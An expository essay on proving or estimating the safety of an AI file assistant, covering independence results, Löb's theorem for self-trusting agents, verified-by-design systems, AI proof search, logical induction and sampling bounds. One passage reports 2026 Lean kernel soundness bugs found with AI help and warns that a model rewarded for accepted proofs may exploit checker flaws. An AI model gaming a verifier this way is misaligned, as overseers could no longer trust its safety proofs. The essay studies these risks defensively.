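Let T be any theory that includes Robinson arithmetic, such as Peano arithmetic or ZFC. T proves every true Σ1 statement. For example, suppose the assistant issues a forbidden command at step 4,812 of some run. Checking this takes a finite calculation, so T proves that the command appears at step 4,812, and therefore that it appears at some step.

This has different consequences for different kinds of claim:

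- If "the assistant never issues a forbidden command" is independent of T, it is true. If the assistant did issue one, T would prove that it did, and so would refute the claim.
- If "this run eventually produces a report" is independent of T, it is false. If the report did appear, T would prove that it did.
- If "every request eventually gets an answer" is independent of T, it may be true or false, since no finite run can prove or refute it.

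### The same loop with all three kinds of claim

Recall the employee who asks a perfectly obedient assistant with unlimited memory to run the 215-state machine and delete the payroll file if it halts. Suppose the assistant must then also write "finished" in a log, and receives no other request to delete anything. Assume that ZFC is consistent, so the machine never halts, and that ZFC proves no false claim that a machine halts.

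The assistant also answers other employees' requests, numbered from 1. One version answers request n once the machine has run for n steps without halting. Another version answers nothing until the machine halts.

| Claim | Form | Does ZFC settle it? | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant never deletes the payroll file | Π1 | No | Yes |
| The log eventually says "finished" | Σ1 | No | No |
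| The first version answers every request | Π2 | No | Yes |
| The second version answers every request | Π2 | No | No |

Suppose a manager adds to ZFC the axiom that "finished" will eventually appear in the log. Like the axiom "ZFC is inconsistent", this one is false but leads to no contradiction, and no observation will ever refute it. If the payroll department waits for the job to finish before making a backup, the department will never make one.

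The manager's theory also proves that the assistant will delete the payroll file, which is false. But it can't prove a false "never" claim because, as Kang and Kim point out, any Π1 safety claim that a consistent theory proves is true. If the claim were false, the theory would also prove that a counterexample exists, and so would be inconsistent. Adding a false axiom therefore can't make a theory prove a false "never" claim unless it makes the theory inconsistent.

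The last two rows of the table are easy to decide because each claim is equivalent to a simpler one about the machine. A proof of independence doesn't always make a claim this easy to decide. *Is the twin prime conjecture independent of Peano Arithmetic?* (2021) looks for a statement that is provably independent even though nobody knows whether it is true, and starts from two true independent statements. The same idea works for the assistant.

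Let A be the 215-state machine. Let B be a machine that searches for a contradiction in ZFC plus the axiom "ZFC is consistent", and assume that this enlarged theory is consistent too. A third version of the assistant answers request n if A halts, or if the assistant finds two primes above n that differ by 2 and B doesn't halt within n steps.

Neither machine ever halts, so this version answers every request exactly when there are infinitely many such pairs of primes. Whether there are or not, ZFC can't settle the claim:

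- If ZFC proved that some request gets no answer, it would also prove that A never halts. It would then prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out.
- If ZFC proved that every request gets an answer, so would the enlarged theory. That theory also proves that A never halts, so all the answers would have to come from the second case. It would follow that B never halts, and the enlarged theory would prove its own consistency.

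Neither argument depends on any fact about primes. If the assistant looks for any prime above n, it answers every request, but if it looks for an even prime above n, it never answers request 2. ZFC settles neither claim.

### Why assuming an independent "never" is unnecessary

Independence would be a good reason to believe that the assistant is safe, but anyone who can prove independence can also prove safety. Smith (2009) explains this for Goldbach's conjecture, which is also a Π1 statement. A proof that some theory of arithmetic neither proves nor refutes the conjecture would show that the conjecture is true.

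Suppose a theory U proves that T doesn't refute the claim "the assistant never issues a forbidden command". If U includes a modest amount of arithmetic, it also proves that T would refute this claim if the assistant ever issued such a command. U therefore proves that the assistant is safe, so there is no need to assume it.

It still matters whether we trust U. If T is Peano arithmetic, U can be ZFC. If T is ZFC, U must prove that ZFC is consistent, because an inconsistent theory refutes everything. The usual choice is ZFC plus the axiom "ZFC is consistent", and few mathematicians would object to it. The 2021 paper on twin primes says there is little doubt that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis from ZF plus the assumption that ZF is consistent would count as genuine.

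Gödel and Cohen proved that the continuum hypothesis is independent of the standard axioms of set theory (ZFC), but they didn't show whether it is true, so mathematicians still discuss whether to adopt it as an axiom.

Most people who say that a network's safety can't be proved have tried to prove it and failed, but haven't proved independence. Independence means that neither a proof nor a refutation exists. The nonexistence of each is a Π1 claim, and failed attempts don't establish either claim. If a verifier runs for a month without an answer, the company therefore has very little reason to think that safety is independent, and it has no evidence from the run that the network is safe.

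### How set theorists justify new axioms

Set theorists don't adopt an axiom just because it is independent, since its negation is independent too. *On a form of intrinsic optimism in Set Theory* (2025) traces the search for better reasons to Gödel's paper on Cantor's continuum problem, published in 1947 and revised in 1964. In it, he described two kinds of reasons for accepting an axiom. A reason is intrinsic if the axiom follows from the concept of a set, and extrinsic if the axiom has good consequences, such as solving old problems or replacing many long proofs with a short one.

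Work on infinite games gives an example of extrinsic support for an axiom. Two players take turns naming whole numbers forever, and a rule determines which infinite sequences the first player wins. In 1970 Donald Martin used a large cardinal axiom to prove that, for every rule in a large class, one of the players has a winning strategy. In 1975 he proved this in ZFC alone for many of those rules, the Borel ones, which confirmed part of what the axiom had implied.

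In *Believing the Axioms. I*, Maddy (1988) compares such reasons with the methods of natural science. She also argues that mathematicians who accept ZFC are wrong to dismiss every further axiom as metaphysics, since some of ZFC's own axioms are justified partly by their consequences. Maddy later proposed that a foundation of mathematics should bring all of mathematics into a single theory and restrict which structures can exist as little as possible. Although the axiom that every set is in Gödel's universe L would settle CH, she rejects it as too restrictive.

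Others doubt that such arguments can succeed. Feferman's *Why the programs for new axioms need to be questioned* criticises Gödel's programme. He also thought the continuum hypothesis was too vague to have a definite answer.

These methods offer little support for assuming that a network is safe. There is no intrinsic reason to assume this, because the concept of a neural network doesn't imply that a particular list of weights never leads to a forbidden command. The extrinsic reasons are weak too, because the assumption doesn't explain anything else or solve any other problem. It does imply that each test run will be free of violations, but the company can only confirm this by running the tests, and they would be equally good evidence without the assumption.

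In *How to choose new axioms for set theory?*, Fontanella (2016) asks what distinguishes an axiom from a hypothesis or a conjecture. "This assistant is safe" is a hypothesis by any of the standards above.

### Why pluralism about CH doesn't carry over

One might reply that developers may not need to choose between "safe" and "unsafe", just as mathematicians don't need to choose between CH and its negation. The best-known defence of this attitude to CH is Hamkins's *The set-theoretic multiverse* (2011), which argues that there are many concepts of set, each with its own universe, and that all these universes exist. *Formalism 25* (2025) describes Hamkins as a realist who rejects only the idea that there is a single universe.

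In a later paper, *Is the dream solution to the continuum hypothesis attainable?* (2012), Hamkins compares CH to a light switch, because set theorists can start from any universe and use forcing to make CH true, then false, then true again. He thinks they have already settled CH, because they know in great detail how it behaves across these universes. He argues that no new axiom could settle it in the way Gödel hoped. Set theorists have worked in so many universes where CH holds, and so many where it fails, that they could not find it obvious that an axiom excluding either kind is true.

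Forcing leaves the whole numbers and every finite computation unchanged, so it cannot change whether "the assistant never issues a forbidden command" is true. Aaronson makes the same point about P versus NP in *Is the P vs. NP problem ill-posed?* Even if ZF neither proved nor refuted that P equals NP, either some Turing machine would solve 3SAT in polynomial time or none would.

Hamkins takes pluralism further than most. He suggests that every universe of sets looks nonstandard from some other universe, which would make even the whole numbers relative. On that view, whether a machine ever halts might depend on the universe. But its first billion steps would be the same in every universe, as would any number of steps that people could actually count. Only commands issued within such a number of steps put the company's files at risk.

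### Assuming that a theory is consistent

Mathematicians have a good reason to adopt some unproved "never" claims. Someone who believes the axioms of Peano arithmetic should also believe that they never lead to a contradiction, even though Peano arithmetic can't prove this. Adding "Peano arithmetic is consistent" as an axiom gives a stronger theory, whose consistency is another claim of the same kind.

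Turing studied what happens if we repeat this step past all the finite stages, as in the construction of L. In 1939 he proved that every true Π1 statement has a proof at the stage just after the first infinite one. So if the assistant is safe, one of these theories proves that it is safe.

This is less useful than it sounds. At an infinite stage, the theory needs a program that lists its axioms, and many programs could do this. To prove a given Π1 statement, Turing wrote the program so that it lists the intended axioms only if the statement is true. So we can't know that the program lists the intended axioms until we know the statement is true. In 1962 Solomon Feferman extended the result to every true statement of arithmetic by adding an assumption stronger than consistency at each stage, but choosing the right programs is still a problem.

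Kang and Kim explain why assuming consistency is still better than assuming safety. A proof in ZFC that the assistant is safe is reliable only if ZFC is consistent. We can prove ZFC's consistency in a stronger theory, but then we have to trust that theory, and so on. The safety proof therefore replaces one unproved Π1 statement with another. But few people have studied the company's claim, which is new, while the consistency of ZFC is a single assumption that all proofs in ZFC share and that mathematicians have studied for about a century.

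### Theories and agents that trust themselves

It may seem harmless to assume a little less, namely that the assistant is safe if we can prove that it is. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that this can amount to assuming safety outright. Let S be any statement, and let T be a theory to which Gödel's second theorem applies. Löb's theorem states that if T proves "if T proves S, then S is true", then T proves S. It follows from Gödel's theorem:

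1. Suppose T proves "if T proves S, then S is true".
2. Let T* be T plus the negation of S. T* then proves that T doesn't prove S.
3. If T doesn't prove S, then T* is consistent, because a contradiction in T* would give a proof of S in T. T* can prove this too, so T* proves its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's second theorem, T* is inconsistent. T therefore proves S.

Now let U be ZFC plus the axiom "if U proves that the assistant is safe, then it is safe". (A theory can refer to itself, just as Rosser's program R can.) By Löb's theorem, U proves that the assistant is safe, whatever its weights are. If the assistant is unsafe, U is inconsistent, since it also proves that some run contains a forbidden command.

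The same theorem causes trouble for an AI agent that relies on proofs and wants to replace itself with an improved version. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) studies it in an agent that has a default action, such as doing nothing. A program that the agent doesn't fully trust can propose a different action, but the agent takes that action only if the program supplies a correct proof that it is at least as good as the default.

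Suppose the proposal is to install a successor that works in the same way. The natural argument for approving it is that the successor will depart from its default only when it has proved that another action is at least as good, so whatever it does will be at least as good as the default. This conclusion assumes that whatever the successor proves is true. If both versions use ZFC, the agent can't prove that assumption, and the argument fails even for an obviously harmless change.

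If we add the missing assumption as an axiom, the theory becomes inconsistent. Fallenstein and Soares use a story to show that the problem doesn't depend on the details of formal proofs. An agent wants a button to be pressed at some point, and doesn't care when. It reasons that if it does nothing now, it will face the same choice at the next step, when it will either press the button or have a sound argument that someone will press it later. It concludes that the button will be pressed either way, so it does nothing. But it reasons the same way at every step, so it never presses the button, and its conclusion is false.

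Fallenstein and Soares describe two partial solutions. In the first, each theory in a list proves that the theories below it are trustworthy, and the agent moves down one level with each rewrite, so an agent that starts at level seven can justify only seven rewrites. The second uses an infinite sequence of sound theories in which each proves that the next is right about "never" claims, such as "the AI never destroys the world". It allows any number of rewrites, but the trust doesn't extend to "eventually" claims.

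More recent work tries to avoid the obstacle. *Working through a small tiling result* (Payor, 2025) suggests that the agent should prove that future safety proofs will exist, instead of proving safety directly. This is easier, because the agent can see from its successor's code that the successor acts only on proofs. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies agents that maximise expected utility, because the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. But Fallenstein and Soares report that one probabilistic system has almost the same problem with the button.

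It isn't clear how much this matters for systems people will build. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Fallenstein and Soares worked, accepts in an announcement that real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on proofs. MIRI's *New report* (2015) nevertheless calls proofs the best formal model available at the time of how an agent could reason about a more intelligent successor. Amin's *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* suggests, more practically, that self-modifying programs should have to supply a proof with each modification.

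### Hardness assumptions in cryptography

Cryptography is a better precedent for relying on something unproved. The RSA encryption system is secure only if factoring is hard. In one standard version of this assumption, any efficient algorithm's chance of factoring the product of two random n-digit primes shrinks faster than any power of 1/n as n grows. A proof of this would also prove that P ≠ NP.

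The assumption that factoring is hard has to be about products of random primes, because for any particular number some short program prints the factors. It also has to specify what kind of computer the attacker has, since Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a large enough quantum computer could factor efficiently.

Cryptographers accept the assumption that factoring is hard because many capable people have tried to refute it and failed, not because they think it is independent of ZFC. Anyone can check a successful attack by multiplying the factors together. Cryptographers can also often prove that breaking a system would require solving the underlying problem, so they know which systems depend on which assumption.

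Attacks sometimes succeed. In 1977 Scientific American published a 129-digit number to factor, with an estimate that this would take 40 quadrillion years. Volunteers factored it in 1994, using better algorithms and about 1,600 computers. That changed how large a key needs to be, but not the assumption that factoring large numbers is hard. A newer system, SIKE, relied on a different problem that cryptographers had studied for about a decade. In July 2022 the US standards agency NIST kept it as a candidate for encryption that could resist quantum computers. Later that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that recovered a key in about an hour on one processor core.

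Even years of failed attacks give only limited support for an unproved assumption, partly because a successful attacker may keep quiet. The assumption that one company's file assistant is safe has much less support. Few people outside the company have access to its weights or a reason to attack it, and their results may not apply to the next version.

### Assumptions about data

Machine learning has its own standard assumptions. In *Machine Learning Beyond Statistical Consistency for Hybrid AI*, Kim and Kang (2026) object to how researchers use them. They call a derivation "proper" if its premises are all mathematical axioms, definitions, recorded observations, or consequences of these. A "mere" derivation also uses a general claim about the data, "admitted as though it were an axiom".

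Kim and Kang's main example is the i.i.d. assumption, which says that examples are drawn independently from the same probability distribution. Probably approximately correct (PAC) learning theory uses it to prove that a learner with enough examples will probably make few errors. They argue that no finite record of observations implies the i.i.d. assumption. They add that once somebody adopts it as an axiom, the guarantee follows no matter what the record contains, so the record doesn't support the guarantee.

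They also consider the i.i.d. assumption circular when the aim is to learn a true probability, such as the chance of rain on a given day. To count how often its forecasts are wrong, a machine would have to know the true chance on each day. Whether it rained doesn't reveal this, because a day can be wet or dry whether the chance was 30% or 90%. The i.i.d. assumption fills this gap by treating the chance as the same on every day in the sample, but that is already a claim about the probability the machine was supposed to learn.

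Kim and Kang accept that PAC learning is very useful in practice, such as for working out how many examples a learner needs. Their own standard is hard to meet. The case that meets it is the probability of a given sentence in a finite collection of everything people have said or written up to some date. They acknowledge that this doesn't cover sentences nobody has used yet, which are the ones a language model most needs to handle.

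A theorem that begins "if the data are i.i.d." is also fine. The objection is fair when people drop the "if" and report the conclusion as a fact. Suppose the company tests the assistant on 10,000 requests from last month, finds no violation, and announces that violations will be rare next month. That conclusion depends on next month's requests being similar to last month's, and the company should say so.

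### Conditions for a reasonable assumption

No one prominent seems to defend assuming that a system is safe because its safety is independent. Kang and Kim discuss safety claims that lack a proof, as does Pérez-Acle, but neither paper recommends this assumption. Kang and Kim's definition of assurance rules it out by requiring people to choose the theory before the statement they want to prove. Otherwise, they could add any statement as an axiom and call it proved.

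Developers will still have to rely on some things that they can't prove. The examples above suggest what to ask about such an assumption.

| Assumption | What would refute it? | What would fail if it were false? |
|---|---|---|
| ZFC is consistent | A ZFC proof that 0 = 1 | Every guarantee that depends on a ZFC proof |
| Factoring is hard | A fast factoring program | RSA encryption and signatures |
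| CH is true | Only a contradiction in ZFC itself | No claim about what a given network does |
| The assistant never issues a forbidden command | One forbidden command | The protection of files outside the folder |
| Every request eventually gets an answer | No finite observation | Any work that waits for an answer |

The company should first write the assumption down as a precise claim about a named version of the system, such as "No delete command from version 3.2 reaches the disk without passing through the filter." Engineers can use a claim like this to work out where to look for exceptions, whereas "The assistant is safe" is too vague. The company should label the claim as an assumption so that nobody later mistakes it for a requirement or a test result.

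The assumption should be refutable by some finite observation. The last assumption in the table fails this condition until the company adds a deadline. The company must also keep logs that would record a violation, because even a refutable claim may go unchallenged for years if nobody checks for violations.

People who want to refute the assumption should then have access to the system, enough time, and a reward for succeeding. A new version of the network needs new tests, since even retraining on the same data can change which attacks work. A record of failed attacks is more useful if it includes what people tried and how much effort they made.

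Finally, the company should work out in advance what it would lose if the assumption were false. If it backs up the payroll file every night and stores the copies where the assistant can't reach them, it would lose at most a day's changes to a forbidden deletion. Without backups, it could lose all its payroll records. The same evidence that the assistant is safe could justify the first risk but not the second.

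## Other ways to act on a safety property without a proof

Besides assuming safety and keeping backups, a company with no proof that its file assistant is safe can redesign the assistant so that the safety property is easy to prove, or have an AI model search for a proof. It can also estimate how likely the property is to hold, or measure how often the assistant fails, but only a proof can establish that the assistant will never violate the property.

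### Building a system that has a proof

Suppose the company wants the assistant to delete at most 100 files a day. It puts the network inside a loop with two counters, d and t. d counts the day's deletions and starts at 0. t counts how many more are allowed and starts at 100. At each step the network outputs a file's name. If t is above 0, the loop deletes the file, adds 1 to d and subtracts 1 from t. Otherwise it does nothing.

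An invariant can prove that d never exceeds 100. The obvious candidate, "d is at most 100", doesn't work, because a single step can break it. It holds when d = 100 and t = 5, but the next deletion makes d equal to 101. The loop never reaches that state, but a proof that looks at one step at a time can't use this fact unless the invariant contains it. A stronger condition works, namely that d + t = 100 and t is not negative:

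- At the start, 0 + 100 = 100.
- A deletion adds 1 to d and takes 1 from t, so the sum stays the same. The loop deletes only when t is at least 1, so t never becomes negative.
- Since d = 100 − t and t is not negative, d is at most 100.

Logicians call such a condition inductive, because induction on the number of steps shows that it holds for runs of every length. The proof doesn't use the network's weights, so it also covers the next version of the network. But the company can't use it to predict which 100 files the assistant will delete.

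Kang and Kim recommend designing any system that contains an AI agent so that its safety is proved before deployment. Engineers have done this for an operating-system kernel and a compiler.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, apply the idea to whole AI systems. They accept that Rice's theorem rules out a checker for arbitrary systems, so they propose starting from a finite set of components that provably have the desired property and combining them only by operations that preserve it. This method can produce infinitely many systems, all of which have the property.

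The components and the operations still need proofs. Suppose one component deletes only files whose path begins with the folder's name, and another only creates shortcuts inside the folder. Neither can delete a file outside the folder by itself. But if the second creates a shortcut to the payroll directory and the first follows it, together they delete files outside the folder.

Melo and colleagues also require the system to halt. A network that runs once on an input of L bits always halts, so one could run it on all 2^L inputs and have a "judge" program accept or reject each output. They call alignment in this case "decidable, though intractable". An agent runs its network in a loop that might never end, so they suggest adding a counter that forces the loop into a final state after a set number of steps.

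They conclude that guaranteed halting makes alignment and other properties decidable. This is right if the total number of steps has a fixed limit, because the system can then read only a limited amount of input. Halting on every input isn't enough. For example, the assistant described earlier responds to a message of n characters by simulating another program for n steps. If it issues a forbidden command whenever the simulated program halts within those n steps, and otherwise answers "OK", the assistant always halts, but no algorithm can decide for every simulated program whether the assistant is safe.

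Even a fixed limit may not help much in practice. Melo and colleagues suggest aiming for about 2^80 possible states instead of 2^1,000,000. Checking 2^80 states at a trillion per second would take about 38,000 years, and there are already 2^80 possible messages of ten 8-bit characters. They acknowledge that halting doesn't make a system aligned. Their paper reports no experiments.

Their most practical proposal is to run the judge on every output while the system is in use and replace any output it rejects with a harmless default, as the delete filter does. The network then needs no proof beyond the guarantee that it halts. This takes extra computation and makes the system somewhat less useful. Somebody also has to write the judge, which is easy for file paths but very hard for harm in general.

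They also propose a weaker method, which subtracts a growing time penalty from the system's reward so that continuing to run eventually lowers the total. This guarantees halting only if the system maximises that reward, which training doesn't ensure. A counter outside the network guarantees halting without that assumption.

### Programs in place of networks

A developer could also replace the network with a program that a verifier can check. Jiang and colleagues did this with C-RASP, the language that models what transformers can compute. C-RASP programs work by counting. To recognise balanced brackets, for example, a program counts the opening and closing brackets up to each position. It accepts if the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones and the totals match at the end.

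Their tool translates such a program into Lustre, a language for control software, and passes the translation to the verifier Kind2. If Kind2 succeeds, it either proves the property for inputs of every length or returns a counterexample. A random search generates the programs, and each counterexample becomes a new test for the next round.

In one experiment, the tool received a correct program and had to find a smaller one that accepts exactly the same inputs. It succeeded on 15 of 18 benchmarks, with 10 to 91 seconds of verification on each. In the other experiment, which is closer to a safety problem, it had to find a program that fits a set of labelled examples and never accepts an input that a given specification excludes. It succeeded on 11 of the 18 benchmarks within the 300-second limit.

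On the bracket benchmark, a search that used only examples found a program that was right on 99.5% of held-out inputs. With a correct program to compare against, the tool needed 21 rounds, but the verifier proved the resulting program correct on every input.

These programs are stand-ins for transformers. According to Jiang and colleagues, existing translations into C-RASP start from idealised transformers rather than ordinary trained ones. The proofs would therefore protect the company's files only if the company deployed the program instead of its network.

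### Letting AI search for proofs

The company could have an AI model search for a safety proof, and Kang and Kim's Proposition 1 describes what a better search can change. Let a be a problem, such as proving that a particular system is safe, and let w be a candidate answer, such as a proof. A checking program always determines whether w answers a. A second program, the proposer, supplies candidates one at a time, and the search stops after a set number of failures, b(a).

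- Every "yes" from the search is correct, because the checker has accepted an answer.
- As with a search for attacks, the search wrongly gives up on infinitely many problems that have an answer, unless some algorithm can sort the problems correctly.
- With no budget, and a proposer that eventually tries every candidate, the search answers every problem that has an answer and runs forever on the rest.

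All of this holds however good the proposer is. A better proposer changes the order in which candidates arrive, which can make a proof much faster to find. With an alphabet of 100 symbols there are 100^1,000 strings of 1,000 symbols, so a search in alphabetical order will in practice never reach most proofs of that length, while a trained model might propose one on its tenth attempt. But if ZFC is consistent, neither will find a ZFC proof that the consistency network is safe, because no such proof exists.

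The second point doesn't apply to systems with fixed limits, because an algorithm can decide their safety. In principle, one can calculate a budget large enough to make a "no" reliable, but it will usually be far too large to use in practice.

If the search does find a proof, Kang and Kim list four conditions that must hold before the company can rely on it:

1. The checker accepts only genuine proofs.
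2. The theory is consistent.
3. The mathematical definitions capture what people mean by safety.
4. The formal description matches the deployed system.

The first two are themselves Π1 statements, while people have to judge the last two by reading the definitions and inspecting the system. Mathematicians also depend on the first three, but the fourth comes up again with each deployed system. If someone gives the file assistant access to email after the proof is finished, the proof is still valid, but the assistant can now send another program a request to delete the payroll file.

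The first condition failed repeatedly in 2026. Lean relies on a kernel, a program that checks every proof. On 22 July, Lean (2026) released a fix for a bug that let a malicious program get any statement accepted as a theorem. Patrick Hulin had found the bug with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

Three days later, someone published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, which is that you always reach 1 if you repeatedly halve even numbers, and triple odd ones and add 1. Both the kernel and Nanoda, an independent checker, accepted the disproof. On 28 July a researcher traced it to another kernel bug. Openwall (2026) describes this and uses the flaw to prove that 0 = 1. Leo de Moura, who created Lean, commented that "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels".

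Lean's developers fixed that bug the same day. Nanoda did not have it, but a single false proof could exploit both the kernel's bug and a separate bug in Nanoda. In September Lean's developers fixed three more flaws that allowed false proofs, which OpenAI had found with internal models. Nanoda also accepted one of those false proofs.

The September bugs required deliberately constructed input, so they hardly matter to mathematicians who check their own work. They matter much more to a company that rewards an AI model for any safety proof the checker accepts, because the model may find a flaw in the checker before it finds a proof. Running several independently written checkers reduces the risk, though the Collatz episode shows that two can fail together.

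### Assigning a probability

If the search finds nothing, the company may still want to know how likely the assistant is to be safe. Standard probability theory is little help, because when a system has fixed limits, the weights and the rest of the system logically determine whether it is safe. A reasoner who knew them and followed the theory's rules perfectly would already be certain.

In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) study a reasoner that hasn't had time to work everything out. They treat its probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 70 cents means a probability of 70%. Each day, a theorem prover publishes more theorems, the reasoner sets new prices, and traders buy and sell at those prices.

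A trader exploits the market if its possible losses have a limit but its possible gains do not. We value the trader's shares under every assignment of true and false consistent with the theorems proved so far. For example, if the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents forever, a trader who bought one share a day would gain 50 cents on each share once the prover published the theorem.

A logical inductor is a sequence of daily prices that no trader with a polynomial-time strategy can exploit. Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that produces such prices. Roughly, it combines the traders into one large trader and looks for prices at which that trader would neither buy nor sell. A trader's orders must change continuously with the prices, because otherwise a statement like "my price today is below 50 cents" might have no stable price.

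The market could instead pay out only when someone proves a statement. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) points out that this would price a statement's provability. Bets on a safety claim that is independent of the theory would then be worthless, and so would bets on its negation.

In a logical inductor, the price of an independent statement settles strictly between 0 and 1. Suppose the price of "the assistant is safe" approached 0 although the theory never refutes the claim. A trader could buy one share when the price fell below 50 cents, another below 25 cents, another below 12.5 cents, and so on, spending less than $1 in total. Since the theory never refutes the claim, some consistent assignment always makes it true and every share worth $1. The trader's possible gains would then have no limit, which a logical inductor does not allow, so the price can't approach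 0. The price can't approach 1 either, because a trader could buy the negation in the same way.

If ZFC is consistent, the consistency network is safe, but a logical inductor that learns from ZFC's theorems will never become certain of this. Independent "never" claims are true, but the inductor can't use this fact to conclude that the network is safe, because it never learns that the safety claim is independent. A consistent ZFC can't prove that it fails to refute the claim, because doing so would prove its own consistency. The inductor's prices must therefore allow for models of ZFC in which the network accepts an input of nonstandard length.

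If we condition the prices on "ZFC is consistent", they form a logical inductor for the theory with that axiom added. That theory proves the network safe, so the price of the safety claim, which we read as its probability, now approaches $1, although the network's behaviour is the same under either set of axioms.

Even without that axiom, if no violation will ever occur, the inductor learns not to expect one within any period that people could specify. Suppose a machine never halts, and let f be any computable function, however fast it grows. The probability that the inductor assigns on day n to the machine halting within f(n) steps approaches 0 as n grows. However, the inductor's probability of a violation at some point stays above 0.

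All these results are about the long run, and the definition doesn't guarantee that any particular day's price is sensible. If someone set every price on day 23 to zero, the sequence would still be a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues also call their algorithm impractical.

### Heuristic arguments

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, has looked for estimates based on arguments that fall short of proof. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), by Paul Christiano and colleagues, starts from the fact that mathematicians often treat quantities as independent until they find a reason not to.

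For example, we can estimate the number of ways to write 1,000,000 as the sum of two primes. There are 500,000 pairs of positive whole numbers with this sum, and about one number in 13.8 near a million is prime. If whether one number in a pair is prime were independent of whether the other is, there would be about 500,000/13.8², or 2,600, pairs of primes. But the numbers in a pair are either both odd or both even, and almost all primes are odd. Taking this into account doubles the estimate to about 5,200. The actual number is 5,402.

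By the same reasoning, larger even numbers should have even more pairs, so a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture is extremely unlikely. The program that searches for a counterexample and misbehaves if it finds one is therefore very probably safe, even without a proof of the conjecture.

Christiano and colleagues want an algorithm, called a heuristic estimator, that takes a quantity and a set of heuristic arguments and returns an estimate. Unlike a proof, a heuristic argument can be undermined by a later argument. Suppose two filters each miss one forbidden command in 1,000. If we assume their errors are independent, we estimate that both miss the same command one time in a million. Learning that both fail on exactly the same unusual file names would raise the estimate to one in 1,000.

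Formalising this kind of reasoning is an open problem. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) describes one desirable feature. Its title refers to the rule in ordinary probability that today's estimate should equal the average of the estimates one expects to make later.

It is also unclear whether every safe network has a good heuristic argument for its safety. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has suggested that outrageous coincidences in mathematics always have a reason. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) restates this suggestion for circuits, saying that if a circuit behaves surprisingly, a short deductive argument explains why.

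ARC's computational no-coincidence conjecture makes the idea precise for one property. A reversible circuit with 3n input bits and 3n output bits has the property if no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. There are 2^(2n) such inputs, and a random circuit should send about one in 2^n of them to such an output. That makes about 2^n exceptions, or roughly a million when n is 20, so a circuit with none is very surprising. The conjecture is that some fast verifier accepts every circuit with the property when given a suitable short explanation, but rejects 99% of random circuits whatever explanation it is given.

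This is weaker than having a short proof for every such circuit, which would exist if NP = coNP. The verifier may accept a few circuits that lack the property, so its acceptance is only evidence that a circuit has it. The conjecture also doesn't give a way to find the explanation, and it applies to circuits, so a developer would need a similar result for trained networks.

### Bounding the failure rate by sampling

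Sampling doesn't require looking at the weights. Suppose the company draws n requests independently from the distribution the assistant will face, runs it on each, and finds no violation. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. With 10,000 clean trials, the upper bound is about 0.03%. The 95% describes the method: if the true rate were above the bound, a clean record would occur less than 5% of the time. It is not a 95% probability that this particular assistant is below the bound. If the company finds one violation in its n trials, the bound rises to about 4.7/n.

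At 1,000 requests a day, even a violation rate of 0.03% gives about 110 violations a year. Bringing the bound below one expected violation a year would take about 1.1 million trials without a violation.

The trials must also be independent. If the 10,000 requests are 100 randomly chosen ones repeated 100 times each, and the assistant always responds to the same request in the same way, there are only 100 independent trials and the bound is 3%.

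A change in the inputs can weaken the bound. If no request is more than k times as likely in use as it was in testing, the failure rate can be at most k times higher, so the bound becomes 3k/n. If instead a fraction δ of the requests are of a kind that never appeared in testing, the assistant might fail on all of them, so the bound becomes about 3/n + δ.

| Clean trials | Same inputs | Some requests up to 50 times as likely | 2% of requests are of a new kind |
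|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 15% | 2.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 1.5% | 2.03% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 0.015% | 2.0003% |

More trials help in the second and third columns, but hardly at all in the last. The values of k and δ are also assumptions about future requests, and past test results can't confirm them.

The problem is worse when an attacker chooses the requests. Suppose the assistant fails on one request in a billion. Ten thousand random trials will almost certainly miss these failures, and the bound of 0.03% will be correct for ordinary traffic. But an attacker who finds one of the failing requests can send it every time, which makes the failure rate on the attacker's requests 100%.

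Sampling is therefore best for requirements where an occasional failure is tolerable and nobody is trying to cause one. The company could use it to estimate how often the assistant deletes a file that an employee still wanted from inside its folder, and rely on a proof about the filter to protect files outside the folder.
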